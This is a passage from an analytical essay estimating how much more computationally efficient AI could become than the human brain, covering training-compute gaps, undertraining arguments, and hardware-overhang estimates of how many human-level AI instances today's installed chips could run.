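DaemonicSigil asked why the multiplication has to be analog. Erasing the two 8-bit inputs of a digital multiplication takes at least 16 times 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV, which is nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000 eV. But no known circuit comes near 0.32 eV, and Cannell objected that the figure leaves out reliability and wiring. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" rather than imply that the brain is near the limits of physics. With that qualification, his claim may still be right, but it is mostly about engineering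 limits, which future inventors can get around, unlike the second law of thermodynamics.

### From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

Cannell was arguing against a particular scenario, in which an AI of about human ability rewrites its own code, becomes orders of magnitude more efficient, and develops advanced nanotechnology within days or even hours. His reasoning across the two discussions goes roughly like this:

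1. The brain's hardware is close to the limit for a conventional computer of its size and power.
2. Evolution optimised the brain's wiring and learning algorithms over the same period, so they are efficient too.
3. Chips are approaching the same limit, and nanotechnology can't take them far past it.
4. An AI therefore can't become orders of magnitude more efficient in a short time, either by rewriting its code or by redesigning its chips.
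5. Its abilities can then grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware and energy, so progress will be mostly smooth.

Even if premise 1 is true, we can infer little from it about how capable an AI can become. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on what a person eats, while an AI can fill a building. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory". Engineers can also cool a computer by pumping liquid nitrogen through it, while a brain depends on blood to carry away its heat.

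Energy is also cheap for anyone building AI. In the prize discussion, Byrnes considered a machine that matches a person but draws 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 2 dollars an hour, well below his local minimum wage. Cannell answered that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million such machines. That limits how many there could eventually be, but 250 million tireless workers would already transform the economy. Cannell thought the supply of graphics chips was then a far tighter limit than electricity.

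AI uses much more energy than brains. Cannell calculated that a graphics chip needs around $10^{-11}$ joules just to fetch one 8-bit number from its memory. Doing so $10^{14}$ times a second, once for each synaptic operation, would take about a kilowatt, or 100 times the brain's 10 watts. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that the brain is orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than AI at learning and adapting over a lifetime. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 30 years, as much as a single 10-kilowatt data-centre rack uses in 22 days.

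Toyoizumi and colleagues look for the causes of the brain's energy efficiency in its architecture, signalling and learning algorithms. They also point to its steady energy use across different activities, and suggest that it saves effort when active by making the most of background processes that continue at rest. If they are right, part of the energy gap between the brain and AI comes from how the brain organises its work rather than from its components. That would give AI developers something to copy, and so more room to improve AI, but it wouldn't show whether AI could become more efficient than the brain.

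### Efficient hardware and poor algorithms

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because the scenario Cannell opposes begins with an AI improving its software, and efficient hardware can run a wasteful program. One participant in the prize discussion expected that a brain, like a large artificial network, could lose many neurons and still compute much the same thing. Cannell agreed that hardware efficiency and software efficiency are separate questions. He replied that people rate a graphics chip by the operations it can perform, even though a student's first experiment may use it very badly.

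The relation is easy to write down. Let $e$ be the energy a machine uses per operation, so that its power is the number of operations per second times $e$. Then the most by which any machine could reduce the brain's power for the same work is

$$\frac{C_{\text{brain}}}{C_{\text{min}}} \times \frac{e_{\text{brain}}}{e_{\text{min}}}$$

Yudkowsky and Cannell disagreed about the second ratio, which compares the energy the brain uses per operation with the physical minimum. Algorithmic headroom over the brain is the logarithm of the first ratio, which compares the number of operations the brain uses with the number the best possible algorithm would need. The second ratio doesn't determine the first. If Cannell is right that the second ratio is only 6, a better algorithm might still need only a thousandth of the brain's operations. If the second ratio is half a million, the brain's algorithm could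 still be the best possible, and a machine would need as many FLOP/s as the brain but less electricity.

This also means that we can't infer from the brain's energy use how unreliable its parts have to be. Each synaptic operation uses hundreds of thousands of electronvolts, while a single switch needs only about one to be almost perfectly reliable, so thermodynamics doesn't force synapses to fail half the time.

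Physics limits how many operations the brain can perform. With 20 watts at body temperature, it can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such limits are a useful reply to people who think the brain's computation could be almost any size, but he compared the method to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. The limit is millions of times higher than Carlsmith's simplest range for the brain, even though a FLOP involves more than one bit.

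Evolution provides the only real link between efficient hardware and an efficient algorithm. The best argument for premise 2 is that the pressure that made neurons energy-efficient should also have removed useless spikes. Cannell adds that the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain, so its learning algorithm is much older than human intelligence and evolution has had plenty of time to refine it. He also cites his early predictions that scaling up neural networks would work. He acknowledges, though, that his argument about the algorithm is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

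Evolution can only remove inefficiencies that small changes to a living brain can fix. It cannot replace axons with metal wires, which carry signals millions of times faster. It also selected for survival and reproduction in an environment without mathematics or computer science. One participant noted that some scientists achieve a hundred times as much as others with brains that use about the same power. Cannell attributed such differences to small variations in the brain that compound with different experiences. Even if that is right, brains that use nearly the same amount of energy can differ enormously in what they achieve.

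## How far algorithms could surpass the brain's

If the brain's overhead factor is 10 or less, better components save a machine at most one order of magnitude. A better algorithm might save much more, and we can't put an upper limit on that saving by measuring the brain. People have mostly used examples such as chess to argue about how much it could reduce the compute needed to run an AI. For the compute needed to train one, there is an itemised estimate, which recent figures from an AI company help to update.

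### Chess and the honeybee

In 2018 Paul Christiano pointed out that people once thought chess required all of a person's intelligence, but a computation much smaller than an insect's brain turned out to play it far better than any human. Byrnes quotes this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and roughly checks it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks a network like AlphaZero's has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses.

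The comparison holds for the number of parts, but less clearly for the number of operations. A network like AlphaZero's applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position could take about 3 billion multiplications and as many additions. Carlsmith's simplest conversion gives a bee with a billion synapses and human-like firing rates only $10^8$–$10^9$ FLOP/s, so the program would exceed the bee at one position per second. At 1,000 positions per second, which is enough to beat any person, it would need about $6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. That is still below the lowest figure for the human brain, $10^{13}$, though the brain figure includes parts that chess doesn't need and a player can't switch off.

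Chess is a favourable example for machines because evolution never selected humans for playing it. Christiano thought that human brains are better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both.

This is compatible with his expectation that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient, because the brain could be nearly optimal at recognising objects and very inefficient at proving theorems. In that case, an AI that only did research would have a much lower $C_{\text{min}}$ than one that had to do everything a person does, and a fast takeoff needs only an AI that does research.

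### A mind on a 1982 chip

Yudkowsky went much further than Christiano. He claimed that a superintelligence could probably write a program that runs on a 286, a chip Intel launched in 1982, and thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed this on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. A 286 ran at roughly 10 million cycles per second and needed many cycles for each FLOP, so his claim puts $C_{\text{min}}$ at least six orders of magnitude below the lowest figure for the brain.

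Byrnes knows of no written justification for this and reports an objection about vision. To process video in real time, a computer has to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small picture of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second has about 9 million pixels per second, which leaves a 286 about one cycle for each. However, this only rules out a mind that has to watch video, and one that read and wrote text could avoid the problem.

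Byrnes's own objection, about memory, is harder to avoid. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, and he suspects the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge to be enough. A program can sometimes recompute a fact instead of storing it, but a 286 is probably too slow for that. His lower estimate of what a human brain stores is 10 gigabytes, about 600 times as much. If Kim Peek's 9,000 books would compress to 3 gigabytes, 16 megabytes would hold about 48 of them, with no room left for the program. That might cover a narrow specialty, but hardly everything a person knows.

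### Doubts about beating the core algorithm

Byrnes describes two views of how efficient machines will become compared with the brain. Some people expect machines to become far more efficient, because evolution is short-sighted and barely selected for skills like writing code. Others expect them to remain far less efficient for a long time, because evolution gave the brain many finely tuned mechanisms that programmers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, since he thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

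He is also skeptical of the first view. When people propose a better way to structure intelligence, he usually concludes that the brain already does it or does something better. Leaving out functions that an AI doesn't need, such as smell, might save a factor of 2. An architecture designed for science could save more, because humans have hardly evolved since science began, but he doesn't estimate how much.

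In Byrnes's account, the largest saving comes from not imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 million cycles per second. A programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a PC that ran 1,000 times faster. In the 1990s, less faithful software had played the same games well enough on PCs running at 25 million cycles per second. Perfect imitation therefore took at least 120 times as many cycles as the less faithful software.

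Byrnes guesses a factor of about 100 for the brain and says that he offers no justification for it. That factor would lower his upper bound of $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which he calls very conservative, to $10^{12}$ FLOP/s. But the $10^{14}$ figure may already include part of this reduction, because counting one FLOP per spike greatly simplifies the neuron. The rest of the reduction is an algorithmic gain, because it would be available even if neurons never failed.

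Byrnes's biggest worry about his own estimate is that researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses. They could still reach human-level AI through sheer scale, but without the more efficient algorithm, that AI might need orders of magnitude more computation than a brain, even if $C_{\text{min}}$ is low.

### An itemised estimate for learning

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate takeoff. One input is their estimate of how much more efficient training could become before reaching *effective limits*, the point beyond which nobody can make AI software more efficient in practice. They split this estimate into two parts, the improvement needed to match the efficiency of human learning and the improvement possible beyond that.

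They put a human lifetime of learning at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is what a brain performing $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would do in 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds. They then assumed that an AI able to take over all AI research would need $10^{28}$ FLOP of training, which makes its training four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Since both figures are very uncertain, they widened this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

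For the distance beyond human learning, they listed seven possible gains:

| Possible gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More experience than a human lifetime allows | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better-quality material | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
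| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination in large teams | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

People spend at most eight hours a day, and probably far fewer, learning what they need for their work. Good teachers teach more in an hour than poor ones, and an AI could prepare better lessons than any teacher, including demonstrations of superhuman skill. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals, a lack of weight sharing, and synapses that learn only from what happens near them. A chip, by contrast, can adjust every parameter in a network according to the final error.

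Combining all the best mutations found across humans might raise a person's intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Evolution searches blindly and can get stuck with poor designs. For example, a giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. Copies of an AI could also coordinate by sending each other their internal activity directly, whereas people have to use language.

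Multiplying all the low figures gives

$$10 \times 3^6 \approx 7{,}300$$

and multiplying all the high ones gives

$$10^5 \times 10 \times 300 \times 100 \times 10 \times 30 \times 10 = 9 \times 10^{13}$$

The low and high estimates of how far algorithms could surpass the brain's are about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought that 14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might overlap, so they lowered the high estimate to 10. Adding the gap of 2–6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives a total of 6–16.

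The paper's cut to 4–10 orders of magnitude is larger than it looks, because it in effect lowers the average by about two. If each range were an independent guess, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the total would average about 9 orders of magnitude and exceed 10 about a quarter of the time, whereas a range of 4–10 averages 7. Some deduction makes sense. The gains may overlap, since a brain built from the best human mutations might be better because it had a better learning algorithm. Coordination also makes a team more capable without helping any one member learn from less data.

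The ranges are mostly guesses, as the paper acknowledges. It gives no reason why a better learning algorithm should save at most a factor of 30 rather than 3,000, and it says the true gain could exceed the upper figure. But gains this large would be unprecedented. The biggest improvement in training efficiency that the paper cites, for the language model GPT-2, was about a factor of 100 in three years.

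Davidson and Houlden use these figures to describe how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. Headroom, as defined earlier, is how much less computation an AI could need for the same performance. It could be far smaller, and the paper doesn't estimate it. Subtracting these gains from the compute a person needs to learn would also be a mistake. Ten orders of magnitude below $10^{24}$ FLOP is $10^{14}$ FLOP, which a brain performing $10^{15}$ FLOP/s does in a tenth of a second, and nobody could become an expert in that time.

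### Is the brain undertrained?

More than a third of the 14 orders of magnitude comes from the claim that people don't live long enough to train their brains properly. The claim relies on a rule that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 by training several hundred models, and then used to train the language model Chinchilla. With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. The researchers found that the best balance was about 20 tokens for each parameter.

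If each of the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses is a parameter and each second of life provides one data point, a 30-year-old has had $10^9$ data points. Under the rule, the brain would need $2 \times 10^{15}$, which would take about 60 million years to collect.

To see how much compute this might waste, we can use the formula the DeepMind researchers fitted to their results. The prediction error $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens is

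$$L = E + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $E$ is error that no model can avoid. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP. With the brain's figures, the middle term is about 0.007 and the last is 1.24, so almost all the avoidable error comes from a lack of data. A model with only 250 million parameters and 8 billion tokens would have roughly the same error, because it would be slightly worse off for size and better off for data. Its training would take about $10^{19}$ FLOP instead of $6 \times 10^{23}$, a saving of about 4.7 orders of magnitude. A similar calculation that Forethought reports gives 4.5.

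The same calculation implies that a model with 250 million parameters would match a person, which is a good reason to doubt the argument. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 700 times as many, and was far less capable than a human expert. The formula describes brains poorly, either because the brain learns far more from each data point than these models do or because a second of life contains far more information than a token.

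Byrnes reached a similar conclusion. He thinks there is probably some truth in the argument, which Carl Shulman has also made, but raises three objections:

- The brain's memory doesn't seem nearly large enough. At his later limit of $10^{12}$ bits, the brain stores only one bit for every 100 synapses. If it has $10^{12}$ effective parameters instead of $10^{14}$, the formula's saving falls from 4.7 to 2.7 orders of magnitude.
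- People's skills often level off with practice, but an undertrained brain should keep improving as it gets more experience. Byrnes says this evidence isn't clear-cut, because ageing also affects skills.
- The cortex learns so differently from a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, that there is little reason to expect the same rule to apply even roughly.

The argument does offer an explanation for one real difference between brains and AI, which is the ratio of the computation used to learn a job to the computation used to do it for a year. For a person who becomes a competent engineer by age 20, the ratio is about 20. Holden Karnofsky estimated, apparently by extrapolating from language models, that it would be several hundred million for AI. If people could keep learning for millions of years, their ratio would be much closer to AI's. Byrnes himself mostly explains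 the difference by saying that different algorithms have different ratios.

Alternatively, the brain may learn well from little data because it has so many synapses. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) suggests training networks with far more parameters than their data seem to justify, in a way that pushes them from memorising examples to finding general rules. Gwern calls the proposal speculative, but if it is right, shrinking the brain to the size its data seem to justify would remove synapses it needs to learn from so little data.

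The list's range of 1–5 orders of magnitude seems too high at the upper end. The rule for transformers supports the high figure, but there is little evidence that brains follow that rule.

### Where unreliable parts fit in

The list doesn't include overhead from unreliable components. This would have to be an eighth item, because the physical constraints on the list would remain even if every synapse worked perfectly. The figure for human learning includes any such overhead, because it counts everything the brain does over 30 years.

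If the overhead factor were 100, the brain's learning algorithm would need only

$$\frac{10^{24}}{100} = 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

on reliable components. The AI that needs $10^{28}$ FLOP would then be six orders of magnitude less efficient than this algorithm, instead of four. With a factor of 10, the most that the evidence supports well, the figure would be $10^{23}$ and the gap five. The true change could be smaller still, since some of the brain's randomness may help it learn.

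This saving also overlaps with the one from undertraining. If 99 in every 100 synapses were copies that existed only to offset failures, the brain would have $10^{12}$ effective parameters, and undertraining would waste 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 4.7, as in Byrnes's memory objection. Reliable parts would save two orders of magnitude, but the saving from undertraining would shrink by the same amount, so the final figure would stay near $10^{19}$ FLOP. Anyone who accepts the undertraining argument in full therefore can't also count a large saving from noise.

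### What frontier models used in 2026

The starting point of $10^{28}$ FLOP now looks high. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) provides data on how Anthropic's models have improved in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text.

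The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more, and guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for Claude Fable 5.0.

How far this is from human learning depends on the figure for the brain:

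| Brain's running compute (FLOP/s) | 30 years of learning (FLOP) | Gap from $10^{28}$ FLOP | Gap from $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 6 orders of magnitude | 4 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 4 | 2 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2 | 0 |

Using the middle estimate of the brain's computation, most of the 2026 Claude models are within two orders of magnitude of human learning efficiency. For Nesov's guess, the gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude. If effective limits remain 4–10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, the distance from current models to those limits falls from 8–14 orders of magnitude to 6–12. Using the highest estimate of the brain's computation, current models already learn with no more computation than a person.

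These models can't yet replace every researcher at an AI company, so they aren't quite the AI that Davidson and Houlden had in mind. If training the first one that can takes $10^{27}$ FLOP, it will use three orders of magnitude more compute than human learning, by the middle estimate. Davidson and Houlden assumed a gap of four, so developers would have made some of the gains before takeoff began.

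Neither side of the comparison includes all the work behind the result. A developer may train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one, but the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Likewise, the $10^{24}$ FLOP for a person leaves out evolution and the thinking of everyone who wrote the textbooks that person learned from.

Prediction error is also an unreliable measure of ability. Radar Digital notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. This is another problem for the undertraining argument, which depends on a brain and a model being equally capable if they have the same prediction error.

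Gains in training efficiency also depend on scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that activates only some parts of a network at a time makes a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. The gains for the largest models may therefore overstate how much less compute could be used to train a merely human-level model.

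### How much people learn from how little

*Data efficiency* is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience, however much computation it uses. People still seem far ahead of AI on this measure, at least in language. They see at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood, according to *Flapping Airplanes*, a company profile from startups.gallery. The biggest AI models train on tens of trillions (Potter 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*), roughly 10,000 times as many.

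The comparison changes if we include everything people see. Cannell's 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the eyes and other senses give a person about $10^{15}$ bits in a lifetime, a thousand times more than the $10^{12}$ bits in the text that trained GPT-3. But at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, 30 years of behaviour amount to only $10^{10}$ bits, a hundred times less than GPT-3 had. People born blind miss most of the sensory data and still become scientists, so much of it can't be necessary for learning to think.

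In the same essay, Cannell argued that AI had already caught up in some areas. One was ImageNet, a test in which a program names what is in a photograph. By 2021 a program could match a trained human expert after learning from about 100 labelled pictures per category. A person who looked at each picture for a second or two would need about 40 hours to go through the same set once. The program went through it several times, but the person would also have seen perhaps a billion unlabelled images by the age of 32.

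Cannell's other example, Go, depends on an arithmetic error. He estimated that a professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and that AlphaZero reached champion level after the same number. He based the AlphaZero figure on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which he gave as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At his 100 positions per game, the correct total is 4 million games, or 100 times what the professional plays. This is much closer to AlphaGo Zero's 5 million games, and it removes his evidence that AI had learned Go from as few games as people do.

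Cannell himself noted that AlphaZero also imagines far more possible moves for each one it plays than a person does. EfficientZero, a later program, learned Atari video games to human level from only two hours of play, but it also imagined a huge number of steps. Both programs can do this because their networks are tiny and run fast. Cannell estimated that text models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance, which is close to what the largest models now use.

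Some investors are betting that AI can close this gap. Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, aims to train models on far less data and calls the brain "the floor, not the ceiling". TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes the founders' approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company raised a billion dollars in October 2026. The fact that people already learn from far less data is stronger evidence than this investment that AI could do so too.

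A model that learns from less data may not need less compute to run. In TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), co-founder Aidan Smith says he suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's, and gives the brain as a precedent. The undertraining argument involves the same trade-off in reverse. Its small model saves 4.7 orders of magnitude of training compute but needs eight times as much experience as the brain, which would take about 250 years at one data point per second.

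The brain evolved to make the opposite trade-off, using a lot of computation to learn from each experience. That may be worthwhile for an animal, which has only one short life to learn in and can be killed by its mistakes. An AI developer with plenty of text can instead train a smaller network on more of it. Where data are scarce, as in a new field of science or an experiment that takes months, the developer may need to use more computation on each observation, as the brain does.

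## Hardware overhang

Premise 4 is that the world already has far more hardware than a human-level mind needs. If so, whoever finds the missing algorithm can run it on a huge scale without waiting for more chips. Forecasters call this surplus a *hardware overhang*. The surplus can include chips already in use, because their owners can switch them to a more valuable program.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the idea in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If the software for human-level AI is very hard to write, computers will keep getting cheaper for years after they are fast enough to run it. By the time someone writes it, hardware will be so plentiful that many copies of the first human-level program can soon be running. A harder software problem would therefore make AI arrive later but more suddenly. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats hardware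 overhang as one reason a takeoff might be fast.

The number of minds that can run at once, at human speed, is

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{installed}}}{C_{\text{mind}}}$$

where $C_{\text{installed}}$ is the FLOP/s of all installed AI chips and $C_{\text{mind}}$ is the running compute of one mind.

Ordinary hardware growth gradually raises the top of this fraction. According to *AI chips*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. An overhang in Shulman and Sandberg's sense appears when a new algorithm makes the bottom small.

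A pause in training could create a surplus of hardware without any new algorithm. If governments banned large training runs for two years while factories kept selling chips, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. People also call this an overhang, but its size depends on the length of the ban and on chip sales, not on how efficient the brain is.

### How many minds could run

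Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many counts as 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a newer Epoch count, in which more than 60 of the largest sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

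This may be somewhat high, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. If the total starts at 16 million and grows 2.6-fold a year, Epoch's latest growth rate for computing capacity, it reaches 28 million in July and 39 million by early December. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain. At 44 million, the installed total is about $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s.

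Any overhead factor $R$ multiplies the population directly:

| Brain's running compute (FLOP/s) | Minds with no overhead ($R=1$) | $R=10$ | $R=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 9 billion | 90 billion | 900 billion |
| $10^{14}$ | 900 million | 9 billion | 90 billion |
| $10^{15}$ | 90 million | 900 million | 9 billion |
| $10^{17}$ | 900,000 | 9 million | 90 million |

An algorithmic gain of 100 would have the same effect as an overhead factor of 100. Either one matters most in the bottom row, where it would raise the number of machines from the population of a city to that of a large country. In the top row, the machines would outnumber living people even without that increase.

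So premise 4 doesn't depend on premise 1. Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the median Metaculus forecast in early 2023 was that an AI on a par with humans would need $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Even at that very pessimistic figure, today's chips could run 300,000 such AIs. No single company has all the chips, but OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and a tenth of the bottom row is 90,000 minds.

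In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that the chips Nvidia produced in 2021 could perform $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, equal to about 5 million brains at $10^{15}$ each, and perhaps more than the computing power of the 3.6 million people born in the United States that year. He expected graphics chips to overtake all human brains combined in about a decade. At the same figure per brain, the 2026 total is only about 1% of humanity's, but growth of 2.6-fold a year would bring it level in 2031, about when he predicted.

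### Memory and bandwidth

The table assumes that every chip runs at full speed and that a mind needs only arithmetic. But a chip also has to store the mind's knowledge and fetch it fast enough to use.

Cannell multiplied $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses by 5 bits each to get about $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes. A single graphics chip from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a network of that size at brain speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. The network would therefore have to be spread over about 1,000 chips, which together could do the arithmetic for about 1,000 brains.

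Cannell's solution is to run 1,000 copies at once. By his later figures, a chip from around 2022 could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting if it ran only one copy. With 1,000 copies, it can fetch a synapse's weight once and use it for all of them. The population in the table would then be about right, but running just one mind would be expensive, and the smallest useful machine would be a cluster of 1,000 chips.

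Companies now serve language models in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can read all the parameters from memory in about 0.9 milliseconds, and has to do so for every token the model writes, whether it is serving one user or hundreds. With requests of about 8,000 tokens, it can serve around 870 users before arithmetic becomes the limit. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the limit is 130 users, because each user's request takes more computation.

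Sharing works only while all the copies have the same weights. People's synapses change as they learn, so two copies that learned different jobs would end up with different weights and need separate storage, unless they could merge what they learned or store only the differences. Without sharing, memory could be a far tighter limit than arithmetic. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks by the end of 2025, with 13.4 and 20.7 terabytes of fast memory each. Together they hold about 800,000 terabytes, enough for about 6,400 separate minds of 125 terabytes each. The same racks, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time, could do enough arithmetic to run about 16 million minds at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each.

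Byrnes thinks a mind needs far less memory than this, at most 10 gigabytes by his first estimate and 100 by his later one. The same racks would hold 80 million separate minds at 10 gigabytes each, or 8 million at 100. Estimates of the number of independent minds therefore differ by a factor of more than 1,000 depending on what synapses are assumed to store, which is at least as large as any plausible overhead factor.

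Byrnes also thinks that memories could be fetched fast enough. He uses the example of the RTX 4090, a graphics chip for gaming PCs, which performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s and reads 1,000 gigabytes per second. It could read through 10 gigabytes of memories 100 times a second, or 100 gigabytes 10 times, though 100 gigabytes would not fit on one such chip. A mind probably wouldn't need to read everything each time anyway. Byrnes points out that people often fail to recall something until a friend gives them a hint, which wouldn't happen if the brain checked every memory for each thought. He put a 75% chance on one such PC being enough to run a human-level mind, meaning one that can do science as well as John von Neumann, at human speed, assuming developers have had a few years to improve the algorithm.

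But if the brain needs its spare synapses to learn, an AI might need a cluster while it is learning and fit on a gaming PC once it has finished.

Real chips also fall short of their specifications. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a similar Kimi model, the calculations fit best when they assumed 65% of the advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of the advertised memory speed. Running a language model faster raises the cost of each token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, taking into account memory, arithmetic and the links between chips. We therefore can't assume that hardware able to run 90 million minds at human speed could run 900,000 at a hundred times human speed.

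Measuring capacity in FLOP/s can even give the wrong growth rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit computing power.

### Will the first systems leave any slack?

The table divides today's computing power by what an efficient mind would need, but the first human-level AI may not be efficient. Developers might reach that level by brute force, with a system so wasteful that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. There would then be no surplus hardware at first, and the number of human-level AIs would grow step by step as efficiency improved.

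Byrnes accepts that this could happen but doubts that it has to. Researchers run many more experiments on small machines than on giant clusters. If one found a new type of algorithm that learned much faster, a start-up or university group might develop it to human level on the computers it already had. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) goes further and guesses that a single gaming chip would be enough even to train such a system. He doesn't think language models can lead to such a system, however large they get. He bases his view on the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

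So far, the most capable systems have come from companies with enormous amounts of hardware. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. No comparable system has come from a small machine, although that doesn't rule out the discovery Byrnes has in mind.

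However, a company that trains a model on a large cluster doesn't need the whole cluster to run one copy of it. According to Kaplan, most 2026 Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Spread over 100 days, $10^{26}$ FLOP is about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The same machines could then run about 12,000 copies at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each. The brute-force objection holds in full only if running one human-level system takes nearly as much computing power as training it. This is possible if the system thinks for a very long time about each problem or needs thousands of agents working together.

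Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 give a rough idea of how much computing power one agent uses. Epoch estimated that if all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 ran this model, they could produce 20 billion tokens per second for requests of 8,000 tokens, or 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long agent tasks. At the 35 tokens per second that Epoch assumed each user expects, the chips could run 570 million short streams or 14 million long ones. Dividing the chips' total computing power by the number of streams gives about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s per short stream and $10^{15}$ per long one.

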